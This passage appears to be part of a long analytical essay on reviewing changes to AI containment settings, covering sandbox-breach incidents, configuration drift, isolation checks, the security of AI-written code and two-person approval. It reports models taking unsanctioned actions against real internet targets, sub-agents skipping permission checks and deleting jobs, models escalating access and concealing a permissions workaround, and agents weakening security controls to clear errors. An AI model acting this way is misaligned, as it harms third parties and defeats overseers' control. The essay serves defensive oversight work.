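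Nobody knew about the flaw, so a reviewer of the original design could not have objected to it. At most, the reviewer could have asked what would stop a model that got through the boundary, and insisted on a second barrier. thezvi blames the breach on a longer series of failures at OpenAI. If that is right, some earlier decision may have deserved more scrutiny, but the flaw would still have been there.

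The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave the models it was testing internet access. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary, summarises the results. AISI ran one challenge 122 times with several models between 25 and 28 July. In ten runs, or about 8%, a model took unsanctioned action against real targets on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol. The most serious was an attempt to plant harmful code in an open-source project. AISI disclosed the incident on 4 August.

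Opening the connection loosened the model's containment, but the testers wanted it because a sealed test cannot fully show how a model behaves on the real internet. A second approver would probably have accepted that reason. A good reviewer could still have insisted on conditions, such as a list of permitted targets and a monitor that could stop any run that went outside that list.

Anthropic has since adopted a similar approach for evaluators who test its unreleased models. If a test needs internet access, Anthropic and the evaluator first work out whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that goes outside its scope. It is more useful for a reviewer to examine that question than to check whether someone typed the setting correctly.

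### Old instructions on a sensitive system

Anthropic's *Risk Report* describes another failure, this one inside the company. An employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computer cluster that held very sensitive resources. According to thezvi, old instructions led the agent to start sub-agents that skipped permission checks. Anthropic's monitoring covered neither the employee's use of AI nor the sub-agents.

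One of the sub-agents then deleted many jobs from the cluster, which is how people found out. Anthropic believes the agent was trying to delete only its own jobs, but *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* says the company has no monitoring record that could confirm this.

The instructions to skip permission checks may have been reasonable when they were written, since skipping the checks avoids many interruptions and carries little risk on a machine with nothing valuable on it. The same instructions become dangerous when someone uses them on a more sensitive system, even if nobody edits them. A rule requiring review of changes would have given a reviewer only one chance to object, when the instructions were new and perhaps harmless.

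A time limit would suit this kind of failure better. If every exemption from permission checks expired after 90 days, someone would have to justify renewing it under current conditions. Anthropic went further and added controls that would very likely have stopped the sub-agents from skipping the checks, whatever their instructions. Its monitoring still does not cover all employees or all use of sensitive clusters.

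### Drift between the approved and running configurations

Drift is a growing gap between the configuration that people approved and the one that is running. It often starts small. For example, an engineer may open a connection by hand during a fault and forget to close it, an update may reach only 197 of 200 machines, or a new server may start from last year's settings. The file in the repository stays as the reviewers approved it, so rereading it won't reveal the drift.

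Irregular's tests do not quite fit this description because, according to Lahav, they were never sealed and so could not have drifted from a sealed state. The old instructions at Anthropic fit better, although in that case the text stayed the same while the systems around it changed.

Faults built up in Anthropic's training environments, the simulated tasks on which its models practise. Anthropic found that some training runs had accidentally rewarded or penalised models for their written reasoning, which the company avoids because it could teach a model to hide its thinking. Engineers traced the error to several misconfigurations and found other problems "born from messy code accumulating over time". In April they froze all changes to these environments for about a month, rebuilt the review process, and required every repaired environment to pass certification again.

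During the freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments in use. The problems included broken tasks and scoring that a model could cheat, so the figure is not a rate of containment faults. It suggests, though, that a laboratory can accumulate many errors despite automated review. Anthropic had been producing environments faster than its systems could vet them, and human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

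Safeguards can also fail without anyone noticing. Filters meant to keep certain transcripts out of Anthropic's training data did not work for several generations of models, according to the company's report as quoted by thezvi.

Suppose a sandbox has a 1% chance each week of losing its isolation through drift that does not appear in any pull request. The chance of this happening within 26 weeks is 1 − 0.99²⁶, or about 23%, and within a year about 41%. Stricter review of proposed changes would not lower either figure. A weekly test of the running sandbox would limit how long the fault could last to about a week, though it would not prevent it.

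Reviewers judge what a configuration would do if it took effect, and verification can then check whether the running system behaves that way. But a test needs an intended state to compare with the real one, and people decide on that state through review. If reviewers approve a bad domain, a test that compares the proxy with the approved list will still pass.

The right test also depends on the limit being checked. A connection test would have caught Irregular's open sandboxes. At AISI, the same test would have confirmed that the internet was available, as the testers intended. For the contractors' platforms, Anthropic would have needed to send a message that the classifiers should block and see whether the model answered.

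### Checking isolation before each run

Anthropic now asks partners that test its less restricted models to verify the sandbox configuration before every evaluation, and says that it follows the same practice internally. By default, the sandbox should permit only one outside connection, to the service that runs the model. A basic check could work as follows:

1. Before the model starts, a small program inside the sandbox tries to reach several outside addresses by every route the sandbox has.
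2. The same program contacts the service that runs the model. If this fails too, the program itself may be broken.
3. A second program, outside the sandbox, contacts the same outside addresses. This rules out the possibility that the first program failed only because those addresses were down.
4. The run starts only if every forbidden connection failed and every permitted one worked. The system saves the result with the run's transcript, so that an auditor can find it later.

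This check would very probably have stopped the Irregular runs, because the models used a connection that was already open. Anthropic lists careful validation of every internet path among the measures that could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely.

The check would not have stopped OpenAI's models, because a sandbox with an undiscovered flaw can pass an ordinary connection test. Anthropic's guidance therefore also calls for a harder test, in which the model itself tries to escape before the evaluation begins. People closely supervise this test, which runs without internet access and, ideally, inside a second sandbox.

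Connection tests take little machine time. At 30 seconds each, testing all 141,006 runs in Anthropic's first search would have taken about 1,175 hours, and a laboratory could run many of them in parallel. According to Anthropic, each run that ended in a break-in involved 10 to 34 hours of active work.

A test at the start of a long run can't catch a connection that opens several hours later, so a person or program also has to watch the traffic during the run. Anthropic has built a monitor that blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person when a model aggressively probes the boundary or unexpectedly gets online.

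Anthropic found that its live monitors reliably catch the behaviour seen in the Irregular incidents. Some newer monitors that read transcripts afterwards would have missed the case of the harmful software, because the model's reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. A connection test avoids this problem, since its result depends only on whether traffic gets out.

A check would also have exposed the false statement in Anthropic's prompt. Claude had been told as a fact that it had no internet access, which gave it a reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise. Anthropic now advises evaluators to write such limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet". An instruction still applies if the environment is misconfigured, although the model may not follow it.

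### Why disclosed failures understate what review does

A review rule had a clear chance of preventing only one of the five failures in the table. This is only weak evidence against review, because disclosed failures, like the bugs in Anthropic's claude.ai analysis, don't include the bad changes that reviewers stopped.

Suppose reviewers at a laboratory stop 95 of 100 dangerous containment changes in a year, and two of the remaining five lead to incidents. Another six incidents have causes that review could not have addressed. Review would then look useless in six of the eight public cases, although it had stopped nearly every dangerous change. To estimate the real benefit, outsiders would need to know how many containment changes reviewers reject or correct, and how serious those changes were.

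The sample is also very small. The four Claude incidents at Irregular and the one at Meta share a partner and apparently a cause, so they reveal little more about the causes of failure than a single case would. METR (2026) reported at the end of August that an initial scan of its own evaluations found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. That is mildly reassuring about other evaluators, but an initial scan can miss an incident, as Anthropic's did.

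Most of the detail comes from Anthropic, perhaps because it publishes more than its competitors rather than because it fails more often. According to The Next Web, no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards. Anthropic's account is also incomplete, because the company removed one incident from the public version of the *Risk Report*, although a Claude model that reviewed the draft judged that incident among the most informative about how Anthropic's models behave.

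Outside checks have been limited so far. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication, though it made no redactions. METR's investigation of the four Claude incidents has much wider access, including to transcripts and employees, and may establish more about how the tests came to be open.

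Anthropic did not say in its July and August posts who wrote the faulty settings or whether an AI model helped. The incidents are therefore evidence about how containment fails, but not about whether AI-written containment changes fail more often than human-written ones.

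## Whether changes written by AI need more scrutiny

There are three possible reasons to watch AI authors more closely than human ones, and each requires a different response. If AI-written code contains more security errors, reviewers should read all of it more closely, whichever file it is in. If one model repeats the same error across many changes, whoever finds the error should search for it in the model's other changes. If a model has a conflict of interest when it edits its own limits, it should not make the final decision on those edits, however good its code is.

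### Code that works and code that is secure

*Asleep at the Keyboard?* (Pearce et al., 2022) tested the coding assistant GitHub Copilot on tasks that invited well-known types of security flaw. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026) reports that about 40% of the resulting completions were vulnerable. The figure is mainly of historical interest, because Copilot completed short pieces of code at the time, while today's agents write and test whole features.

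*Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of ways to improve AI-written code, points out that the standard coding benchmarks measure only correctness. A model can therefore score very well on them while writing insecure programs. Newer tests give each program separate scores for whether it does its job and whether it resists an attack.

*BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) tests models by having them build the server side of web applications, then running attacks written by experts. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses features that programmers had added insecurely to open-source projects and later fixed. The researchers deleted each feature, asked an agent to write it again from a description of what it should do, and ran the tests that came with the human fix. The newest test, *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026), turns 150 real vulnerabilities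 into 450 tasks, ranging from a single function to a large set of source files, with instructions that never mention security.

Endor Labs, a security software vendor, has rerun the tasks from Zhao and colleagues with newer models. *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less* (Haynes, 2026) reports the scores. According to *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (Compagna, 2026), the scores exclude solutions that a model appears to have remembered from the original fix, as well as some tasks with unfairly strict tests. The table gives one or two leading models for each test.

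| Test | Tasks | Model | Code works | Code works and is secure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vero and colleagues | 392 | OpenAI o1 | 62% | About half of working programs, averaged over all models |
| Zhao and colleagues | 186 | Claude 4 Sonnet | 57.0% | 11.8% |
| Haynes (vendor) | 179 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 37.4% |
| Haynes (vendor) | 179 | GPT-6 Astra | 82.1% | 34.1% |
| Wu and colleagues | 450 | Claude Fable 5 | About 90% | 25.1% |

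The security of AI-written code is improving quickly from a low base. In the vendor's runs, Fable 5.0 scored 19.6% and Fable 5.1 scored 37.4%. But only 67 of Fable 5.1's 156 working solutions were secure, so a reviewer could infer very little about security from a solution passing the functional tests.

None of these tests gave people the same tasks. Zhao and colleagues chose tasks that a human programmer had got wrong, so the original programmers would score zero. Fable 5.1 scored higher, but this doesn't show that it is more careful than people in general. The scores also don't measure the share of ordinary changes that are harmful, because most ordinary changes contain no such trap.

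### Destinations nobody said to refuse

For containment, the breakdown by type of flaw is more useful than the totals. The models that Wu and colleagues tested did best on memory errors, where 34.3% of attempts produced code that worked and was secure. They did worst when the defence was an unwritten policy, such as which data to withhold or which destinations to refuse. One flaw of this kind is server-side request forgery, in which an outsider gets a server to contact an address it should not. Only three of 126 attempts (2.4%) at tasks involving this flaw succeeded.

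Writing an egress allowlist also means deciding which destinations to refuse. The comparison is imperfect because the models were writing application code rather than network rules, and the result is based on only seven vulnerabilities. Still, the result suggests that a model may write a clean, working allowlist change without considering what else the new destination makes possible.

Wu and colleagues added one sentence to the prompt asking for secure code and reran four models. For three of them, the share of tasks with working, secure code rose by about 16 to 22 percentage points. The reminder helped with most flaws, but the rates for request forgery and information exposure remained among the lowest.

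A more specific instruction might work better. Farinha (2026), in *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution*, asks whether a model fails because it can't write the secure version or because nobody told it what was required. Farinha, who works at a security firm, gave a model security requirements from Farinha's own manual and ran it on 28 scenarios from *BaxBench*. Among the programs that worked, the secure share rose from 17 of 26 to 18 of 21, but the number of secure programs rose by only one because fewer programs worked. Some had become too strict for the tests, and one would not start because the test's secret was only 11 characters long.

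The sample is too small to show a reliable gain, but the trade-off would suit containment, because changes that are too strict are easier to notice there than changes that are too loose. In the invented data-loading case, the engineer could have told the agent that sandboxes must not be able to send data to the new site. The agent might then have found another way to supply the samples.

### Infrastructure code

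Infrastructure code resembles containment settings more than web application code does. It describes servers, networks and permissions in text files, and a tool such as Terraform then creates whatever the files describe. A mistake in the files, such as an overly broad permission, carries over directly to the running system.

*Can Developers rely on LLMs for Secure IaC Development?* (2026) tested ChatGPT and Gemini on scenarios drawn from insecure scripts on GitHub. Even when the prompt asked for secure code, 44% of ChatGPT's scripts and 34% of Gemini's contained "security smells", patterns that often indicate a weakness, and the models gave no warning. *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform* (2026) ran seven models on 17 scenarios for Amazon's cloud and checked the results with two security scanners. It found that valid syntax, Terraform's ability to carry out the file and compliance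 with the security rules were partly independent, so passing one check did not reliably predict passing the others. Similarly, the one-line allowlist change passed every test the laboratory had, but this did not show that it was secure.

A model asked to repair a faulty file can remove a scanner's warning without making the system safer. *TerraProbe* (2026) distinguishes repairs that merely pass the check that raised the warning from repairs that someone could trust. The scanner that raised the warning should therefore not be the only check on the repair.

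Human-written infrastructure code often has flaws too. *TerraProbe* cites an earlier survey that found overly broad administrator permissions in 84.5% of Terraform repositories, most of which people presumably wrote. That figure is a share of whole repositories, so it can't be compared with a share of single scripts. *Compared to What?* (2026) criticises the research on AI-written infrastructure code for counting flaws only in code from models. A high count could mean that models are error-prone, that they write more infrastructure per file, or that the scanner flags almost any file. Its own benchmark also runs the same tools on human-written files. A laboratory could make the same comparison with its own containment files, provided it still has enough that people wrote.

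### Weakening a control to clear an error

Pull requests that teams have merged into established products would be better evidence than benchmarks, since they show which errors reviewers miss. Deng and colleagues studied real code, but only in applications where an AI agent had written at least 90% of the lines and made at least 90% of the commits. They audited 200 of these applications that were live on the internet, using AI tools to find possible flaws and two human experts to confirm them. The audit found 1,186 flaws, and 91% of the applications had at least one.

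This does not show that AI code is worse. Deng and colleagues also give much lower figures from OWASP, a non-profit that tracks software security. For example, broken access control affects 3.7% of applications in OWASP's data and 64% in theirs. But they warn that the two datasets differ too much in scope and method for a direct comparison. Many of the applications in their dataset also probably had little human review, unlike code at a large laboratory.

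Of the 1,186 flaws, 100 arose because the agent cleared a visible error by weakening or bypassing a security control. This is the mistake to expect in a containment change, because a working sandbox produces errors whenever an agent tries something it shouldn't. An agent trying to finish a job may have trouble telling a correct refusal from a broken connection.

Deng and colleagues then took 70 of the flaws, restored each project to its state before the flaw appeared, and gave an agent the same job. The flaw came back in 434 of 1,680 runs (25.8%) across different models and prompts. With the default setup, the flaws that came from clearing an error returned in 13 of 27 runs. Asking for code that was "ready for production" cut the overall rate from 25.7% to 11.0%, but asking the agent to review its own changes cut it only to 23.8%.

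A detailed technical prompt raised the rate to 45.7%, apparently because the agent followed the specification more literally and used less of its own judgement. If an expert tells an agent exactly how to edit an allowlist, the agent may therefore make the edit without objecting.

These results justify careful review of AI-written containment changes, but they don't justify a stricter standard for AI than for people, because nobody has measured people on the same work. The volume of changes is a stronger reason to add reviewers. Suppose one containment change in 500 is harmful, whoever writes it. A team that makes 50 changes a month will make a harmful one about every ten months. If agents raise the number to 250, the team will make a harmful one about every two months.

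Reading every change closely would be expensive. Haynes estimates that reviewing Fable 5.1's 156 working solutions would cost about $7,800, at half an hour each and $100 an hour, while generating them cost $672. The half hour is an assumption, and Endor Labs sells products for this problem. But $50 a change is easier to justify for a few containment files than for most of a company's code.

### The same mistake in many files

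If one model writes a hundred connectors, it may get the same setting wrong in all of them, whereas a hundred engineers would make different mistakes.

Some evidence suggests that a model's errors follow patterns. Security experts working with Wu and colleagues examined 20 failures from each of six models and found that the patterns differed between models. GLM-5.3 tended to allow everything when the specification was unclear, which would be particularly bad in containment code, and it sometimes wrote checks that the program never called. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol often reproduced existing code from memory, including its vulnerability.

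Deng and colleagues ran each combination of task and setup three times, which gives a rough measure of how much the outcome depended on chance. If every run had been an independent draw at the average rate of 25.8%, all three would have agreed about 43% of the time. They agreed in 78% of cases. The outcome therefore depended heavily on the task and setup, and less on chance. But people may find the same tasks hard too, and the study has no human runs for comparison.

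Repeating the same error across many files changes how harm is distributed more than how much harm to expect. Suppose an AI model writes 1,000 connector files for a laboratory. If each file has an independent 1% chance of a dangerous error, about ten will be bad. If the model instead has a 1% chance of misunderstanding a setting that every file uses, the expected number is still ten, but either none or all 1,000 will probably be bad.

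An error in all 1,000 files is easier to find than an error in only ten. A reviewer who checks five files is certain to include a bad one if all of them are bad, though she still has to recognise the error. If only ten are bad, she has about a 5% chance of including one. A laboratory that finds an error should therefore search for it in every change by the same model, which it can do only if it records which model and version wrote each change.

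Repeating a mistake is more dangerous when layers of containment are supposed to back each other up. If two layers each have an independent 1% chance of a hole, both will have one in 1 of 10,000 cases. If the same misunderstanding caused both holes, the chance could be close to 1 in 100. This is a good reason to avoid having one model write every layer. A different model would not always help, though, because all six models failed on 252 of the 450 tasks set by Wu and colleagues.

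Human-written code can have the same problem, for example when a shared template has a wrong default. AI makes it more likely because one author now writes so much of the code. The right response is to search and sample across files, and reading each change twice as slowly would add little.

### The conflict-of-interest argument

The case for special treatment when a model edits its own limits does not depend on its error rate. It has three premises:

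1. The author benefits from looser limits.
2. The author can tell that the change loosens them.
3. The author would act on that benefit.

Rules for people often require independent review even without evidence of dishonesty. An employee can't approve her own expenses, even if she has never made a false claim, because it is easier to have a colleague approve them than to establish her motives.

It is less obvious whether a model can benefit from anything, but in a narrow sense it can. If a limit stops an agent from finishing its task, removing the limit lets it succeed. Training also rewards models for completing tasks. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview reports a "willingness to perform misaligned actions in service of completing difficult tasks". During training, the model sometimes escalated its access within its environment when something blocked it.

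More access would help with almost any goal, so a model with lasting goals of its own would always have a reason to want looser limits. The evidence that models have such goals is much weaker. Anthropic found no sign of unexpected coherent goals in the model's training. It also looked for training tasks that might reward a model for seeking power and found none that scored highly. But Anthropic was judging its own product, and it acknowledges that its main check of training environments missed some faulty ones.

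The second premise is probably true of simple changes but doubtful for indirect ones. A model that adds a domain to a list of allowed domains can hardly miss that it is allowing something. In Deng and colleagues' runs, the agent explicitly recognised the risk in 90 of the 434 cases where the flaw returned, but left the insecure code in place. The other 344 may include cases where the agent missed the risk and cases where it noticed the risk but did not mention it.

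Zhao and colleagues asked Claude 4 Sonnet to choose the relevant types of weakness from a list before it wrote any code. It chose about seven for each task, although most tasks involved only one, and still missed between a third and just under half of the relevant ones. Newer models are likely to be better at this. That would make honest descriptions of a change more accurate, but it would also make the second premise true more often.

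The public evidence for the third premise consists of rare cases. Anthropic reports that in a few instances, earlier versions of Mythos Preview actively obscured what they had done. One case study in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes a model that covered up a permissions workaround. Concealment matters because an agent that had merely misread a rule would have nothing to hide. However, the same document describes Mythos Preview as the best aligned model Anthropic had trained, by essentially every available measure, and the company rated the overall risk as "very low, but higher than for previous models".

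Anthropic still reviewed the model's behaviour for 24 hours before allowing wide internal use, partly to avoid damage to its own infrastructure, and did not give the model permission to manage access controls. That restriction may not stop a model from proposing an edit to a file that sets those controls. A laboratory that withholds this permission should therefore check whether the model could change access controls through a pull request.

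### Eagerness to finish a task

In most of the known cases, the models seem to have bypassed a limit to finish a task rather than to gain freedom. On this reading, they took clumsy shortcuts, which don't show a conflict of interest, and ordinary review for errors should be enough.

The description seems right on current evidence, but the conclusion doesn't follow. An unnecessary opening in a sandbox allows the same access whether the agent made it to escape or to get its tests to pass. The expenses rule likewise applies both to an employee who cheats and to one who misreads a receipt.

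Anthropic has defined the risk without requiring a motive. Its February risk report listed three possible sources of sabotage: models that persistently pursue dangerous goals, models that pursue them occasionally, and "more innocent mistakes in particularly high-stakes situations". The April update excludes honest mistakes but still covers harm that a model causes unintentionally as a side effect of a misaligned action.

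Motive still affects which kind of review would work. An eager agent is likely to loosen a limit shortly after that limit blocks it, and to describe the change fairly openly. A laboratory could catch many such changes by flagging any pull request from a session in which the sandbox blocked an action. The reviewer would then know to ask whether the block was correct.

An agent with a lasting goal might wait, choose an indirect change and describe it as code cleanup. Marking recent refusals would not catch this, and the agent's description would mislead reviewers, so they would have to work out the change's effect independently. That takes more work, and there is little evidence for such agents, so it makes sense to do it only for changes that loosen a limit several other safeguards depend on.

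The requester can have the same conflict of interest. In the data-loading example, the engineer wanted the new site on the list as much as the agent did, and she could have written the line herself. A rule aimed only at AI authors would have let her approve the agent's change, even though she had as much reason to overlook its risks.

### What counts as a model's own containment

A laboratory with a special rule for models editing their own containment would have to define "own". Agents usually work in separate runs, and a merged change may take effect after the run that produced it has ended. The run that benefits is often a later one of the same model. The contained model might also be a successor or another company's model.

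| Limits the model edits | Risk of errors | Helps it finish its current task | Serves goals that outlast the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own sandbox | Present | Yes, if the limit is blocking the task and the change arrives in time | Possibly |
| A successor's sandbox | Present, and the sandbox will hold a more capable model | Rarely | Only if the model favours its successors |
| A sandbox for another company's model | Present | Only if the author also works there | Only if the model gains from other models having more access |

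Eagerness applies mainly to the first row, because an agent that edits a sandbox it will never use has no task of its own to unblock. It may still loosen a limit because somebody asked it to get another agent's job working.

Anthropic lists a model inserting hidden weaknesses into code to help future misaligned models as a possible route to harm, separate from a model escaping on its own account. No public evidence shows a model inserting weaknesses for that purpose. But ordinary errors are riskier in a successor's sandbox than in the sandbox of the model that wrote the code, because the successor may easily exploit a hole that the current model could not.

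The February report also considers sabotage inside other AI developers, some of which use Claude. At one of these companies, Claude might edit the sandbox that contains the company's own model. Claude would have little reason to favour that model, but it could still copy an insecure pattern from memory or allow connections to a destination that nobody had told it to block.

Whether a model is changing its own sandbox helps explain why someone might distrust the change, but it is a poor test for deciding which changes to review. A rule limited to a model's own sandbox would exempt changes to its successor's sandbox, where a mistake could matter more. Reviewers would also need a current record of which model runs in which sandbox, and the rule could stop applying as soon as the laboratory switched models.

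Authorship is also hard to establish. Deng and colleagues identified AI-written code by the marks that agents leave in a project's history, but an engineer who pastes an agent's suggestion into her own commit leaves no such mark. If AI-written containment changes required stricter review, engineers in a hurry would have a reason to submit them under their own names. Using the same review rule for every containment change removes that reason, and the laboratory can still record the author of each change to compare error rates and search for repeated mistakes.

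## Two-person approval: who is independent, and what a second check catches

A laboratory that applies the same review rule to every containment change must still decide who may approve those changes. Under two-person approval, the first of the three proposals, a change takes effect only after two authorised people agree to it. In the data-loading example, the engineer who asked for a working loader may never have read the new allowlist line, so the colleague who approved it may have been the only person to judge it.

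The value of a second approver depends mostly on their independence. An independent approver neither wrote nor requested the change, and judges it separately from any other approver. Software that counts approvals can't tell whether the second approver thought about the change or just trusted the first.

### Two judgements, two duties or two signatures

Ordinary code review usually requires approval from one person other than the author, so two people have thought about each human-written change by the time it merges. If an agent writes the code, only one person may have thought about it, even though the lab hasn't changed its review settings.

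NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of safeguards, contains a widely used definition of the stricter rule. Under dual authorisation, or two-person control, selected changes "cannot occur unless two qualified individuals approve and implement such changes". Both people must be skilled enough to tell whether the change correctly implements what was approved, and both are accountable for it. NIST also suggests rotating the duty among staff to make collusion harder.

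That wording assumes someone has already decided that the change is a good idea. NIST covers that decision in a separate control on reviewing proposed changes. An engineer who types a request to an agent may skip it. Nobody at the invented laboratory decided that sandboxes should reach a public file site. Approvers of a containment change therefore have to judge both whether the new access is justified and whether the line grants only that access.

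Separation of duties, a different safeguard, divides work among people or roles so that nobody can abuse their authority without help. NIST's example is that staff who administer access controls should not also administer the audits. At a laboratory, one team could edit the allowlist while another kept the traffic logs. The first team could still add a strange destination without anyone's agreement, although the second might notice it later.

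Two signatures can depend on one person's judgement. If a manager signs because the engineer said the change was fine, the record has two names, but only one person examined the change.

Software companies have a more specific standard in SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a framework for protecting software from tampering. Level 4, the highest level in SLSA's Source track, requires "two or more trusted persons" to agree to each change before it enters a protected branch, a version of the code that the organisation guards with rules. They can be the uploader and a reviewer, or two reviewers. A trusted person must be human, so an AI agent cannot be either of them.

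Level 4 also requires somebody to review any edits the author makes during review, and approval for one branch does not carry over to another. The system must show reviewers clearly what accepting the change would do, which in practice means a readable comparison of the old and new text. That comparison may not be enough for containment changes, because a reviewer who sees a default switch from "off" to "on" also needs a list of the sandboxes that rely on it.

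SLSA lets an organisation exempt a "trusted robot", such as a program that updates software packages, from two-person review, provided that no single person can influence the robot's identity or code. This exception makes sense for a simple program with one narrow job. Granting it to a general coding agent would exempt most of a laboratory's code from two-person review, because the agent writes most of that code.

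### When the requester approves the agent's work

GitHub, the largest code-hosting service, already treats the person who asks for a change somewhat like its author. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* and its other documentation, if an engineer asks Copilot, the company's coding agent, for a pull request in a repository that requires approvals, her own approval does not count toward the required number. She may still approve it, but somebody else has to approve it before it can merge.

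The rule prevents an engineer from requesting a change from Copilot and approving it alone. It does not guarantee that two people have judged the change, because a repository that requires one approval will accept a colleague's without the engineer's review. The rule also works only if the code is marked on GitHub as Copilot's, and code that an engineer pastes into her own commit is not.

The table compares six routes to approval. It assumes that the agent submits work under its own identity and that every approver has read the change.

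| Route | People who have judged the change | Independent approvers | Meets SLSA Level 4? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer writes it, colleague approves | 2 | 1 | Yes |
| Agent writes it, requester approves | 1 | 0 | No |
| Agent writes it, colleague approves | 1, or 2 if the requester read it | 1 | No |
| Agent writes it, requester and colleague approve | 2 | 1 | Yes |
| Requester submits the agent's code as her own, colleague approves | 1, or 2 if the requester read it | 1 | Yes |
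| Agent writes it, two colleagues approve | 2 | 2 | Yes |

SLSA counts the uploader as one of the two people its standard requires, so an engineer who submits an agent's code as her own can meet the standard without reading the code. It is fair to assume that uploaders know the code when people write it, but when an agent does, a laboratory should require the requester to read the final version and record her agreement.

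The requester's agreement is useful even though she is not independent. She knows what the loader needs, so she can tell if the agent has allowed the wrong site or more than one. But because she wants the job done, she is less likely to notice that the project could manage without the site. One independent approver in addition to the requester is probably enough for most containment changes. For a change that loosens every sandbox, requiring two independent approvers would ensure that neither approval comes from someone with an interest in the change.

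An approver who did not write the change may still not be independent. A colleague on the loader project wants the sample files as much as the engineer does, and a junior colleague may hesitate to refuse her. A laboratory could require at least one approver who neither works on the project that needs the access nor reports to the person who asked for it.

### How much a second reviewer can add

Suppose that two reviewers each miss 30% of harmful containment changes. All the numbers in this example are illustrative. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%. If they miss exactly the same changes, both miss 30% and the second reviewer adds nothing. In general,

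P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

The last term should be measured directly, because it can't be inferred from the second reviewer's overall record. If two reviewers each miss 30% of all harmful changes, the second might still miss 60% of those the first missed, because those are harder to catch. Then 18% of harmful changes would get past both. In the earlier cost calculation, the extra measure's catch rate *c* would be 40%, compared with 70% if the misses were independent.

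Reviewers miss the same changes when they lack the same knowledge. If neither approver knows that the sample-file site accepts uploads, a second reading of the line won't help. Each may also miss more by relying on the other. Suppose this raises each reviewer's miss rate from 30% to 55%. Even if their misses stay independent, the pair will miss about 30% (0.55 × 0.55), which is no better than one careful reviewer working alone.

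Writing about nuclear security, the political scientist Scott Sagan argues that redundant safeguards, such as extra guards or backup systems, can fail together from a shared cause, and that people shirk when they expect somebody else to catch a problem. He also warns that people who feel better protected may take more risks. For example, an engineer at an AI lab might ask for broad access because she trusts two approvers to cut it down, while the approvers assume that she asked only for what she needs.

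This argument covers what can go wrong but not how often. The closest measurements come from hospitals, many of which have for decades required two people to check certain medicines.

### Double-checking in hospitals

When a second nurse checks a dose independently, she works out for herself whether the drug and dose are right. In a primed check, the first nurse shares information that may influence her, for example by reading out the dose for her to confirm.

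*Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2020), a systematic review by Koyama and colleagues, covered 13 studies and found too little evidence to conclude that double checks reduce errors. The reviewers rated only three of them as good. The table gives four of the most informative results.

| Study | Design | Result with double checks | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
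| Geriatric wards, 1992 | Randomised trial, 129,234 doses | 2.12 errors per 1,000 doses, against 2.98 with single checks | Relied partly on voluntary incident reports |
| Finnish hospital, 2015 | Observation of 1,058 doses | 56% lower odds of an error | Nobody assigned the checks at random |
| US hospital, 2016 | Randomised trial, 5,238 insulin injections | 28% lower odds, but no significant difference after allowing for repeat doses by the same nurse | Nurses who double-checked reported their own errors |
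| Simulated patient, 2018 | Randomised trial, 43 pairs of nurses | 33% found a wrong dose, against 9%; all found a wrong drug, against 54% | The two groups handled different drugs |

The effects are mostly in the expected direction but small or uncertain. On the geriatric wards, the difference was one error avoided in about 1,160 doses. In the simulation, double-checking did better than single-checking, but two thirds of the nurses who double-checked still missed the wrong dose. The policy required a double check for insulin but not for the other group's drug, so some of the difference may come from nurses taking more care with insulin.

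In a later study, *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2021), observers followed 298 nurses at a children's hospital as they gave 5,140 doses. The hospital required a double check for 3,563 of these doses, but nurses made an independent check in only 36 cases (1.0%). The check was primed in 92.5% of cases and incomplete or missing in the rest.

The required checks were not significantly associated with fewer errors (odds ratio 0.89, interval 0.65 to 1.21, where 1 means no difference). Each check took an average of 6.4 minutes, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses. The hospital complied with its rule almost fully, but very few of the checks were independent.

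When double-checking was optional, nurses double-checked 416 of 1,577 doses, and the odds of an error were 29% lower for those doses. Nurses may concentrate harder on checks they choose to make, or more careful nurses may choose to make more checks. The first explanation would be a reason to keep a containment rule narrow, so that requests for a second approval stay rare enough for people to take them seriously.

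Despite these results, the Institute for Safe Medication Practices defends judicious use of independent checks in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them*, while agreeing that good studies are lacking. That seems fair, because with 36 independent checks out of 3,563, the children's hospital could hardly have shown whether such checks work. It did show that a rule requiring a second person rarely produces an independent judgement by itself.

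Koyama and colleagues also describe mechanisms similar to those that worry Sagan. A repetitive check may become automatic, each nurse may leave responsibility to the other, and a junior nurse may not correct a senior one. Observers in the simulated trial saw this deference. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a more recent review, lists practical obstacles such as interruptions, high workloads and the lack of a second nurse. It also warns that a completed record does not prove that anyone checked independently.

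The comparison with software has limits. A nurse usually compares a dose with a prescription, whereas an approver of a new allowlist entry has to decide whether the access is justified. But two approvers can read a pull request separately, while two nurses often stand at the same bedside with a patient waiting.

An ordinary pull request still primes its reviewers. The new line in the data-loading example carried the comment "sample data for loader tests", so the colleague knew what conclusion to expect before judging the site. A more independent check could work like this:

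1. The second approver sees the final change and the list of sandboxes it affects. The system hides the agent's explanation and the first approver's decision.
2. She writes a sentence saying what the models could reach after the change that they could not reach before.
3. The system shows her the agent's explanation and the first approver's sentence. If the accounts differ, the change waits until someone has resolved the difference.

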